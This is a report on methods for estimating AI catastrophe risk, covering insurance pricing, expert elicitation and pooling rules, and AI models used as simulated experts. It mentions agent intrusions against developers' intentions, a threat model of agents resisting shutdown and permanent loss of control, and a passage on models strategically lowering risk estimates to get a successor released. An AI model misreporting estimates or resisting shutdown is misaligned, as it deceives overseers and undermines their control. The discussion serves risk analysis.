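An estimator turns precursors into a risk estimate by multiplying the number per year by the chance that each one leads to the harm. Estimators may eventually know the yearly number fairly well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wanted companies to log them systematically. An increase in recorded incidents could still reflect better reporting rather than worse behaviour.

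The chance that a precursor becomes a disaster is much less certain. Suppose there have been 20 comparable intrusions and none became a catastrophe. The zero-event formula gives an upper limit of about 14% per intrusion. At 20 intrusions a year, that limit would allow nearly three catastrophes a year, so the clean record provides almost no reassurance. An estimator who instead assumes a chance of one in 10,000 per intrusion needs a separate argument, for example that no agent could yet survive its developer's attempt to shut it down.

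### How insurers priced hurricanes and terrorism

Insurers have covered rare disasters despite similar gaps in their loss records. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, American property insurers relied less on their own past losses and more on catastrophe models, a change later reflected in Standard No. 39. Saleh's *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future* lists the five parts of a modern catastrophe model: a set of simulated and historical events, the intensity of each event at each place, the buildings at risk, how easily those buildings are damaged, and the financial terms that determine how much of the damage is insured loss.

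A very small event set shows what the insurer gets from such a model:

| Storm | Chance each year | Insured loss | Contribution to average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 in 10 | $50 million | $5 million |
| Severe | 1 in 50 | $400 million | $8 million |
| Extreme | 1 in 250 | $2 billion | $8 million |

The average yearly loss is $21 million. The chance of a storm that costs at least $400 million is about 2.4% a year, or roughly 1 in 42. An insurer with only 20 years of records might never have seen such a storm.

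This works because modellers can test most of the parts separately. They have measurements of many smaller storms, physical theory about how storms move, and engineering studies of how roofs fail. Insurers already know where the houses are. Estimators of AI risk can often describe what is exposed and sometimes how easily it would be damaged, but they have no physics for simulating the events that would cause the damage. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes this as the central limitation of current risk analysis, because analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't thought of.

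Better science doesn't guarantee better estimates either. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* reports one modeller's claim to the Financial Times that insurers will generally buy whichever model "produces a lower loss estimate" because it lets them do more business. That is one person's view, but the temptation is obvious wherever the buyer can choose the model.

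Terrorism was harder to price than hurricanes because terrorists choose their targets and can change plans in response to defences. After the attacks of September 2001, modelling firms could use engineering to calculate what a bomb of a given size would do to a particular building, but they depended heavily on expert judgement to estimate how often attacks would occur. Many insurers withdrew from the market, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to bring them back. According to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), the Act requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and pay claims up to a deductible. Above a threshold, the federal government pays most of the rest, and it recovers much or all of the money through later surcharges if total losses are low enough.

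The market's recovery doesn't show that insurers learned the true probability of an attack. The federal programme has yet to make a payment (Recamara 2026, *TRIA has never paid a claim*). Nearly 24 years without a qualifying event are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 12%. The programme made terrorism insurable mainly by capping what insurers could lose, so a mistake about frequency was less likely to ruin them.

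Insurers of nuclear power stations seem to have done better with very little data. Trout and colleagues describe the insurers' pricing as remarkably accurate by the 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up a body that inspected plants and pooled incident reports, and insurers gave discounts for good results. Inspectors could examine a few hundred similar reactors at known sites, which is much easier than tracking a general-purpose model across millions of uses.

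### A terrorism exercise for AI

Carpenter and colleagues want to copy one part of the terrorism programme, its "data call". Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to calculate what they would have to pay. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the crash site and how long the cloud service takes to recover, so that insurers work from the same assumptions.

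Carpenter and his co-authors propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The government would write the scenarios, and insurers would estimate the losses with the staff and software they already use to set premiums. They point out that war games about AI already exist, but actuaries don't regularly estimate what the outcomes would cost. The terrorism programme runs on $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version could be cheap.

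The exercise is a kind of reference case, and its results can be useful without an estimate of how likely the attack is. Recamara reports an estimated $14.6 billion in insured losses for the attack on the Virginia data centres, 88% of it in a category of cover that the federal programme was not designed to handle. Officials can act on that gap whether the attack is a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million event.

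Carpenter and his co-authors also expect underwriting discipline to shift attention away from the least plausible catastrophes. An exercise of this design seems unlikely to do that, because the insurers calculate the loss if the attack happens, not how likely it is. If the Treasury chose an absurd scenario, careful insurers would still estimate its cost. An AI version could also ask insurers for a probability, but they would need a sound method for estimating it.

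The scenarios are also narrow, while an AI catastrophe could spread across countries and cause further disasters. Carpenter and his co-authors accept this, but reply that many of the resulting losses, such as those from a widespread computer failure, would resemble losses that insurers already model. They also point out that terrorism looked uninsurable in late 2001. Their case is strongest for cyberattacks and infrastructure failures. A permanent loss of human control would leave nobody to pay claims, and insurers have much less to contribute on that risk.

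### Pricing insurance for AI agents

Insurers have started to price ordinary losses from AI without waiting for such an exercise. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) sorts their responses into exclusions, amendments to existing policies, explicit cover and silence. A silent policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it, so the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in selling explicit cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

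The same report argues that past claims will always lag behind the technology, since the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. It recommends starting from test results and records of how much a customer uses AI, then adjusting for the system's safeguards and the customer's industry. An insurer would add a charge for the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. Using test results is justified for the same reason as using benchmarks generally, except that an ordinary insurer will soon have claims to check them against.

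Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing each task separately, using a log of the agent's actions. The expected payout is the chance of a claim, times the share of the damage attributable to the agent, times the insured part of the loss. For example, an agent might have a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, with 80% attributable to it. If the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit, the insurer expects to pay

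0.01 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $400.

The premium also includes a charge for unusually large losses. An agent that can only read files would cost much less to insure than the same model with permission to delete them.

In a simulation, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 for charging every customer of a product the same amount. But Xu and colleagues had to generate the losses from their own rules because no public record of claims exists. If those rules are right, the result shows how much a customer's circumstances matter, though the simulation didn't test the rules. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, their risk score was only moderately better than chance at identifying dangerous runs. They conclude that a general-purpose agent isn't insurable by itself, and that insurers should cover agents in defined roles with limited permissions and comparable records.

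An insurer can price each customer's risk accurately and still face a very large loss if many customers use the same model. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than about $20 million. If all the customers use one model and its failure affects everyone, the expected payment is still $10 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified dependence on a few underlying models as the clearest new obstacle to insurance. Its data come from what insurers say publicly, so they show which risks insurers claim to cover but not whether the premiums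 are adequate.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and almost none above that. The market may therefore produce useful loss data on everyday failures but little on the disasters that most concern regulators.

### Whether existential risk probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Some critics think policymakers should not use numerical estimates of the worst AI risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about human extinction and similar outcomes in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

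A forecaster can base an estimate on a reference class, meaning a group of similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a group of similar drivers, and different reasonable groups might give answers that vary by 20%. Proposed reference classes for human extinction from AI include the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

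A forecaster can also reason from a tested theory. No large asteroid has struck during recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Physics helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

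Without either of these, the forecaster has to appeal to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI extinction, and think ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under a common scoring rule.

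That number depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. In principle, someone could detect the second forecaster's exaggeration by asking only about independent events with true chances near one in a million. If the forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 such events and none happened, the forecasts would already look too high by the rule of three. The reference class problem is harder, because a good record on rare bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over to AI.

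They also argue from political legitimacy that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can examine, and that a guess expressed as a percentage isn't one. They don't object to forecasting for research or private decisions, and they support forecasts of measurable AI milestones. For policy, they favour measures that help across a range of possible risks and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible.

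One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small or that, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, restrictions on AI would increase it. Policies should then be both adequate if the risk is high and worthwhile if it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable principle for deciding when to limit freedom, but it provides no evidence that the risk is low.

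A related reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and might prevent a $1 trillion loss. On average, it pays for itself if it reduces the chance of the loss by more than one percentage point. A legislator who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the reduction is smaller than that. Both sides can calculate this break-even figure without knowing the true probability, and then argue about whether the measure would reduce the risk by that much.

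Defenders of forecasting add that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. They also value changes in a forecast more than its exact level. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million can agree in advance on which events would make them more worried, and then see whether those events occur. This makes forecasts useful for deciding what to monitor, but it doesn't justify using either number in a cost-benefit calculation.

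### Which AI risks the objection reaches

The objection applies with very different force to different harms, as their three tests show:

| Harm | Reference class | Tested theory | Forecasts that events can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a customer's data | Growing number of incidents | Partial, for agents in narrow roles | Yes, within months |
| AI-assisted ransomware costs small companies more than a set amount in a year | Years of attacks, mostly without capable AI | Partial, for the steps of an attack | Yes, every year |
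| An AI-assisted biological attack kills thousands | Very few attacks | Good for some diseases' spread, poor for attackers' choices | Mostly for intermediate steps |
| Humans permanently lose control of AI | Precursors only | None | Only for early steps |

The objection barely applies to the deleted data. Insurers may price that risk badly at first, but they will correct their prices as claims come in. For ransomware, past losses give a baseline, and the main uncertainty is how much AI changes it. An estimate that is three times too high will look wrong within a year or two, and its author can revise it.

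For a biological attack, trials like Hong's can improve the value for one step, and epidemiologists can estimate how far a known disease would spread. But nobody has a good way to measure how many people will want to carry out such an attack. Without claiming to know how often people will try, an estimator could still report how much a safeguard would reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, which may be enough to choose between safeguards.

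The argument is strongest for extinction and the permanent loss of control. Estimators now have some data on the early steps, from intrusions such as the one at Hugging Face, in which agents acted against their developer's intentions. But they have no cases of an agent that kept control after people tried to stop it. Any value for that step has to come from expert judgement, and a single precise percentage would hide how little evidence supports it.

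## Eliciting and combining expert judgement

An estimator who relies on expert judgement must decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers into one number. The best-known structured method is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The 2025 survey of AI risks used it. The experts answer separately and give written reasons. Between rounds, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and that an assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and several years.

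### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI uses a modified form of Delphi called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert receives the whole risk model with background data and past cases, then works alone. The expert gives a value for every parameter and writes down the reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The research team collates the answers and leads a group discussion of the largest disagreements. Experienced forecasters question the experts' reasoning.
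3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second set of values. Experts don't have to agree, or to change their minds.
4. **Aggregate.** The team combines the second set of values and lets the experts comment on the result.

The experts first answer alone because people tend to shift their answers towards those of whoever speaks first or is most senior. If four experts only adjust the first speaker's number, the team's five answers reflect little more than one person's knowledge.

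SaferAI's questions tie each value to a level of AI capability. An expert might be told the hardest coding task that an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and then estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model could write a certain kind of malware. For each parameter the team aims for about five levels of difficulty. At each level, the expert answers four questions:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
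- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about how the value could be low or high before they commit to a best guess. The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, makes ranges comparable. If two experts both give a range of 20% to 40%, but one is 90% confident in it and the other only 60%, the second is much less certain. SaferAI fits a probability curve to each expert's answers, and more of the probability in the second expert's curve falls outside the range.

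Asking four questions about each of ten parameters at each of five levels, in two rounds, requires 400 numbers from each expert. Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. They save some effort by not asking how AI would change a probability already above 85%.

The protocol is meant to reduce overconfidence, but experts' stated confidence still needs checking. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking readers for 90% ranges on questions about future AI. On how well AI would do in a programming contest, the readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

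A panel's answer also depends on who is on it. In an earlier study led by Murray, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI models of different ability would help someone develop malware. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, although both panels had the same questions and the same baseline of 25%.

### Cooke's classical model

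SaferAI gives every expert equal weight. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a different approach, now called the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The analyst chooses questions from the experts' field that the experts don't know the answers to, but the analyst does or soon will.

For each question, an expert gives three values that they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the truth. These values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, that is about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

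The calibration score measures how well the results fit this pattern. If p<sub>i</sub> is the expected share of answers in interval i and s<sub>i</sub> is the actual share, the mismatch is

I = Σ s<sub>i</sub> × ln(s<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>).

For N questions, the analyst calculates 2 × N × I and uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least that high by chance. This probability is the expert's score. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62, while an overconfident expert whose counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006.

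Calibration isn't enough by itself, because an expert could do well by giving enormous ranges. Cooke therefore adds a score for informativeness,

Σ p<sub>i</sub> × ln(p<sub>i</sub> / r<sub>i</sub>),

where r<sub>i</sub> is the share of the whole scale that interval i takes up. The analyst averages this over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

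An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If the well-calibrated expert has the wider ranges, the products are 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34 and 0.006 × 1.15 = 0.007, so that expert gets 98% of the weight and the other gets 2%. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. A few members of a panel often end up with nearly all the weight.

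### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two approaches in 33 studies that had used the classical model. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and test the result. That test favours performance weights, because experts who happened to do well on those questions get more weight. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 studies.

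"Won" here means a higher product of calibration and informativeness. On the held-out questions, equal weights were better calibrated, while performance weights produced combined estimates about twice as informative. That tradeoff may suit an engineer who needs a usable number, but it is less attractive for catastrophes, where the danger is a range too narrow to include the worst outcomes. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen had tested a smaller group of 14 studies on held-out questions and found no significant advantage for performance weights.

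Sometimes it makes little difference whether experts are weighted equally or by performance. In 2019 a team led by Jonathan Bamber published a study that used Cooke's method to combine 22 specialists' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz found that equal weights gave a median of 120 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, close to the published figure, which used performance weights.

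### Why test questions are hard to write for AI catastrophe

Test questions for glaciologists can cover ice losses that satellites have since measured. Analysts can't write a similar question about an AI agent keeping control after people tried to stop it, because this hasn't happened. They can ask about related matters, such as the number of ransomware attacks reported next quarter, the result of an unpublished uplift trial or the next model's score on a hacking test. Experts who do well on these questions know the field, but they may still judge poorly how a crisis would unfold.

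Experts' estimates of small probabilities are also hard to check, as Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records suggest. Twenty test questions can show that an expert's 90% ranges are too narrow, but they are too few to show whether the expert's 1-in-1,000 estimates are accurate.

An expert's answers to different questions about AI also tend to be wrong together, but Cooke's calibration score treats the questions as independent. If AI progress speeds up, an expert who expected the old pace may be too low on 15 of 20 questions and lose almost all weight for a single mistake. Another expert may get nearly all the weight for one lucky guess about the trend. An analyst can reduce this problem by mixing questions about AI capabilities with questions about crime, defences and the cost of past incidents.

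### Pooling rules

With or without weights, the analyst needs a formula for pooling, which means combining several probabilities into one. The arithmetic mean of n experts' probabilities is

p = (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>) / n.

The main alternative, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p). The analyst then calculates

pooled odds = (o<sub>1</sub> × o<sub>2</sub> × … × o<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

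and converts the result back with p = odds / (1 + odds). The median simply takes the middle answer. The three rules can give very different results when one member of a panel disagrees with the rest:

| Answers from five experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four say 0.1%, one says 20% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Four say 10%, one says 0.0001% | 8.0% | 1.1% | 10% |

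A lone high estimate sets a minimum for the arithmetic mean. If one expert in five says 20%, the pooled figure is at least 4%, however low the others go. A lone low estimate has much more effect on the geometric mean, and a single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure 0%. In both cases, the median is the same however extreme the lone estimate is.

The right treatment depends on why the expert disagrees. The expert who says 20% may be the only biologist on a panel of programmers, or may have misread the question. A formula can't be used to distinguish these cases, but the reason often comes out in the discussion stage of IDEA. SaferAI shows experts the median during the discussion, so that an outlier doesn't distort the summary everyone sees. In the final calculation, it gives each expert's answers an equal share of the random draws, which for a single probability is equivalent to taking the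 arithmetic mean. Each draw uses one expert's values for the whole risk model, unlike the draws in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which mixed different people's answers.

The arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds each have a mathematical advantage. With the arithmetic mean, the averages for separate causes add up to the average total. If one expert gives two mutually exclusive causes of a disaster probabilities of 1% and 20%, and another gives them 20% and 1%, both put the total at 21%. Averaging each cause arithmetically and adding the results also gives 21%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 4.8% for each cause, or 9.6% in total.

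The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. If two experts say 1% and 50%, and a discovery triples everyone's odds, the geometric mean also triples. The arithmetic mean gives 39% if the experts update before averaging and 51% if the analyst updates the average. The arithmetic mean has a different advantage, which is that an event's pooled probability doesn't depend on how finely the possible outcomes are divided. In 1984 the statistician Christian Genest showed that, under general conditions, no rule has both advantages unless it follows one expert and ignores the others.

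Neither mean can give an answer higher than the highest estimate, even when the combined evidence supports one. If three experts all start at 1% and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10%, both means give 10%. But each piece multiplies the odds by 11, so someone who had all three would multiply the odds by 1,331 and arrive at 93%. Some forecasters therefore push pooled estimates away from 50%. That adjustment is hard to justify for AI catastrophe, since most of the experts have read the same papers and their evidence overlaps.

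Analysts also need a rule for pooling ranges. If one expert's range is 1% to 3% and another's is 20% to 40%, averaging the endpoints gives 10.5% to 21.5%, most of which neither expert considers plausible. Drawing half the values from each expert's distribution, as SaferAI's method would, preserves their disagreement.

The arithmetic mean with equal weights is a sensible default for combining experts' estimates of expected losses. The combined estimates for separate causes sum to the combined total, and a serious warning from a minority of experts still affects the result. Estimators who prefer another rule should have to explain the choice, because the result can also depend on whether they combine the estimates before or after multiplying them.

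### SaferAI's falsification test

Reviewers can miss bad numbers even when the protocol is good. Murray and colleagues tested this by replacing three of the 12 baseline probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewriting the reasons given for those three, and sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. They told the expert that some values might be false, but not how many or which ones.

| Step of the attack | Original best estimate | False value | Reviewer's response |
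|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three, and each objection supported moving back towards the original value. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber risks.

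One reviewer and three values can't support much of a conclusion. Even if the three values count as independent trials, a reviewer who catches only 37% of false values would catch all three about one time in 20. Two of the objections were mild, and the reviewer had been warned to look for mistakes, while an ordinary reviewer might not look for them.

The published log also covers only the false values. A reviewer picking three of the 12 values at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of choosing exactly the false ones, but the result would be much weaker evidence if this reviewer also called several of the genuine values a little high. A more convincing test would use many reviewers, give some of them a scenario with no false values, and count false alarms as well as catches. It would also include smaller errors, since SaferAI moved its values by 20 to 65 percentage points.

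### Panels of AI models

Few people understand both AI and a field such as malware or virology, and those who do are busy. SaferAI has therefore used AI models to simulate experts. It gave one model five detailed profiles, including a "red team operator" who breaks into companies' systems to test them, and averaged the five answers.

Lorenz and Fritz automate the whole Delphi process. Five simulated experts give estimates and reasons, another AI model summarizes them anonymously, and the simulated experts revise. The true values in a risk model are usually unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the simulated experts on values they could check, the success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked for an estimate based on the others.

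GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models of 2025, gave estimates whose correlation with the true results was 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other results. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two.

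These results show that the models can use relevant evidence. However, most of the improvement came from revealing which AI agent each result belonged to, so the test largely measured whether the models knew which AI systems were stronger. That knowledge is useful, but it differs from knowing how often criminals will succeed. The test also used a single round of answers, so it provides no evidence about the discussion stage. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

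Comparisons with human panels were mixed. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, which was less than the two human panels differed from each other. Opus 4.1 differed from the same panel by 12.8 points. In a ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the human medians on probabilities but differed on the number of attackers and the number of attempts. For sea levels in 2050 under strong warming, both models gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure.

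A simulated panel is also less diverse than it looks. In the first round of the ransomware study, answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between profiles on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same profile. After the discussion, the gap between profiles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4 points. Five profiles on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their final agreement is weak evidence that they are right. An estimator will learn more by using models from several developers.

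Simulated panels are cheap, which makes it easy to repeat an elicitation. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels gave surprisingly low estimates of ransom size. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The panels' written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts started from the product of these, $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. A human panel could misread a question in the same way, and few research teams could afford to bring it back.

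### Asking AI to estimate AI risk

It is circular to use AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are. Jackson and colleagues warn that as models become more capable and more aware that someone is evaluating them, their answers may become biased or even strategic. A model trying to get its successor released could give slightly low values at every step. If it lowered each of ten probabilities by 20%, their product would fall by almost 90%, though each value could still look plausible.

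Ordinary errors are a more immediate concern than deliberate ones. Simulated experts are trained on much of the same text, so they may share blind spots, including about what AI can do. If an AI model underestimates what systems like it can do, it will also underestimate the risk from them. Agreement with human experts is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows whether the humans are right.

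Developers can still use estimates from AI models, but a developer shouldn't rely only on its own model to estimate that model's risk. Human experts should independently estimate the few values that most affect the result. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may trust human experts more even when AI models are equally accurate, which is another reason to combine the two.

### Which forecasters have earned weight

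Forecasters' track records are another way to decide whom to trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

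Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

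On this record, AI experts and company leaders deserve more weight than superforecasters on how fast capabilities will grow. But most of the misses have one cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the recent, faster rate of progress would continue, and many forecasts assumed it would partly slow down. People who expected the faster trend to continue look skilled on a dozen questions because they were right about one. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, so they might have been just as optimistic if progress had stalled.

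The ranking is less clear over other periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, for instance, and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a hacking benchmark that SaferAI has used in its risk models. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low.

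Skill at predicting capabilities may not carry over to predicting harm. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. Someone who foresaw the leap in capabilities and expected the economy to change just as quickly would have been wrong about the economy. Harm depends on attackers' motives, defences and how people respond, and a mathematics score is little help in predicting any of these.

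*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute) finds that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate on the short-term questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. These scores justify giving both groups more weight than the public, but they can't settle the groups' large disagreement about extinction.

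AI forecasters now also have strong records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. The professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by only 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance, and beat a team of all 274 programs by 12.08 points. When forecasters have a record on similar questions, dropping the weaker ones can clearly help.

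Risk models mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as how often an attack would succeed if criminals had a certain AI model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that specialists still think they trail the best humans. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes some claims that AI has caught up even on ordinary questions, because a prominent leaderboard compares new AI models with human forecasts collected in 2024. This objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by superforecasters.

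So far, nobody has earned extra weight on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An estimator can still weight experts differently for different parameters. AI researchers might get more weight on what the next model will be able to do, police and intelligence analysts on how many groups would attempt an attack, and insurers on how much an attack would cost. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is still an open question whether superforecasters can judge the uplift from an AI model at one step of a cyberattack.

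### What to fix before seeing the answers

With the panel in which four experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, an analyst who has already seen the answers can choose between 0.1%, 0.3% and 4.1% and find a respectable argument for each. The analyst doesn't need to be dishonest. People find it easier to believe in a method when it gives the answer they expected. A standard of practice could prevent much of this by requiring estimators to write down and date the following choices before the first expert answers:

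- the exact wording of each question, including its conditions and units, after a trial with people who are not on the panel
- how the estimator will choose the experts, and which of them have ties to AI developers
- the number of rounds, and what the experts will see between them
- whether all experts count equally and, if not, the test questions, scoring rule, minimum score and parameters to which the weights apply
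- the pooling rule for probabilities and for ranges, including what happens to answers of 0% and 100%
- the grounds for excluding an answer or asking a question again
- for simulated experts, the AI models, versions, instructions and number of runs.

The geometric mean of odds won't work without a rule on extreme answers, and Alex Bates had to choose one while cleaning the survey data described earlier.

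Estimators will sometimes need to change the plan. Lorenz and Fritz were right to reword the ransom question, but they found the problem because the simulated answers looked wrong compared with the human ones. They would probably have missed an ambiguous question if the two sets of answers had happened to match. A standard could allow such changes if the estimator reports both the original and new results and explains the reason for the change, much as actuaries must explain a material departure from their standards.

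## Putting bounds on defensible assumptions

Choosing the pooling rule before seeing the answers keeps an estimator from tailoring the rule to them, but the rule may still be a bad one. A standard of practice therefore also has to specify which choices a qualified practitioner could defend. Specialists in earthquake hazards at nuclear power plants have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and their procedure is the closest precedent for estimates of AI risk.

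### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

To judge whether a nuclear plant is safe, engineers need to know how often the ground beneath it will shake harder than a given level. They calculate this for one source of earthquakes at a time. If a fault produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more once every 50 years on average, and 0.5% of those would shake the plant harder than its design allows, the fault causes such shaking 0.02 × 0.005 times a year, or once every 10,000 years. The engineers add up the contributions of all nearby sources, then repeat the calculation for other levels of shaking to produce a hazard curve, which shows how many times a year, on average, the shaking will exceed each level.

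Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and scientists understand little about what causes them there. In the 1980s two groups therefore relied heavily on expert judgement to estimate the hazard at the region's nuclear plants. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes their methods. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid to study 69 sites, questioned many experts individually and combined their answers. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, covered most of the same sites. It put its geoscientists into teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted the models of how shaking travels through the ground.

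At most sites, the two studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly, but their medians were much closer. One extreme opinion can cause this, because it raises the mean but barely moves the median. The difference between the means had policy consequences, and several follow-up studies failed to explain it fully.

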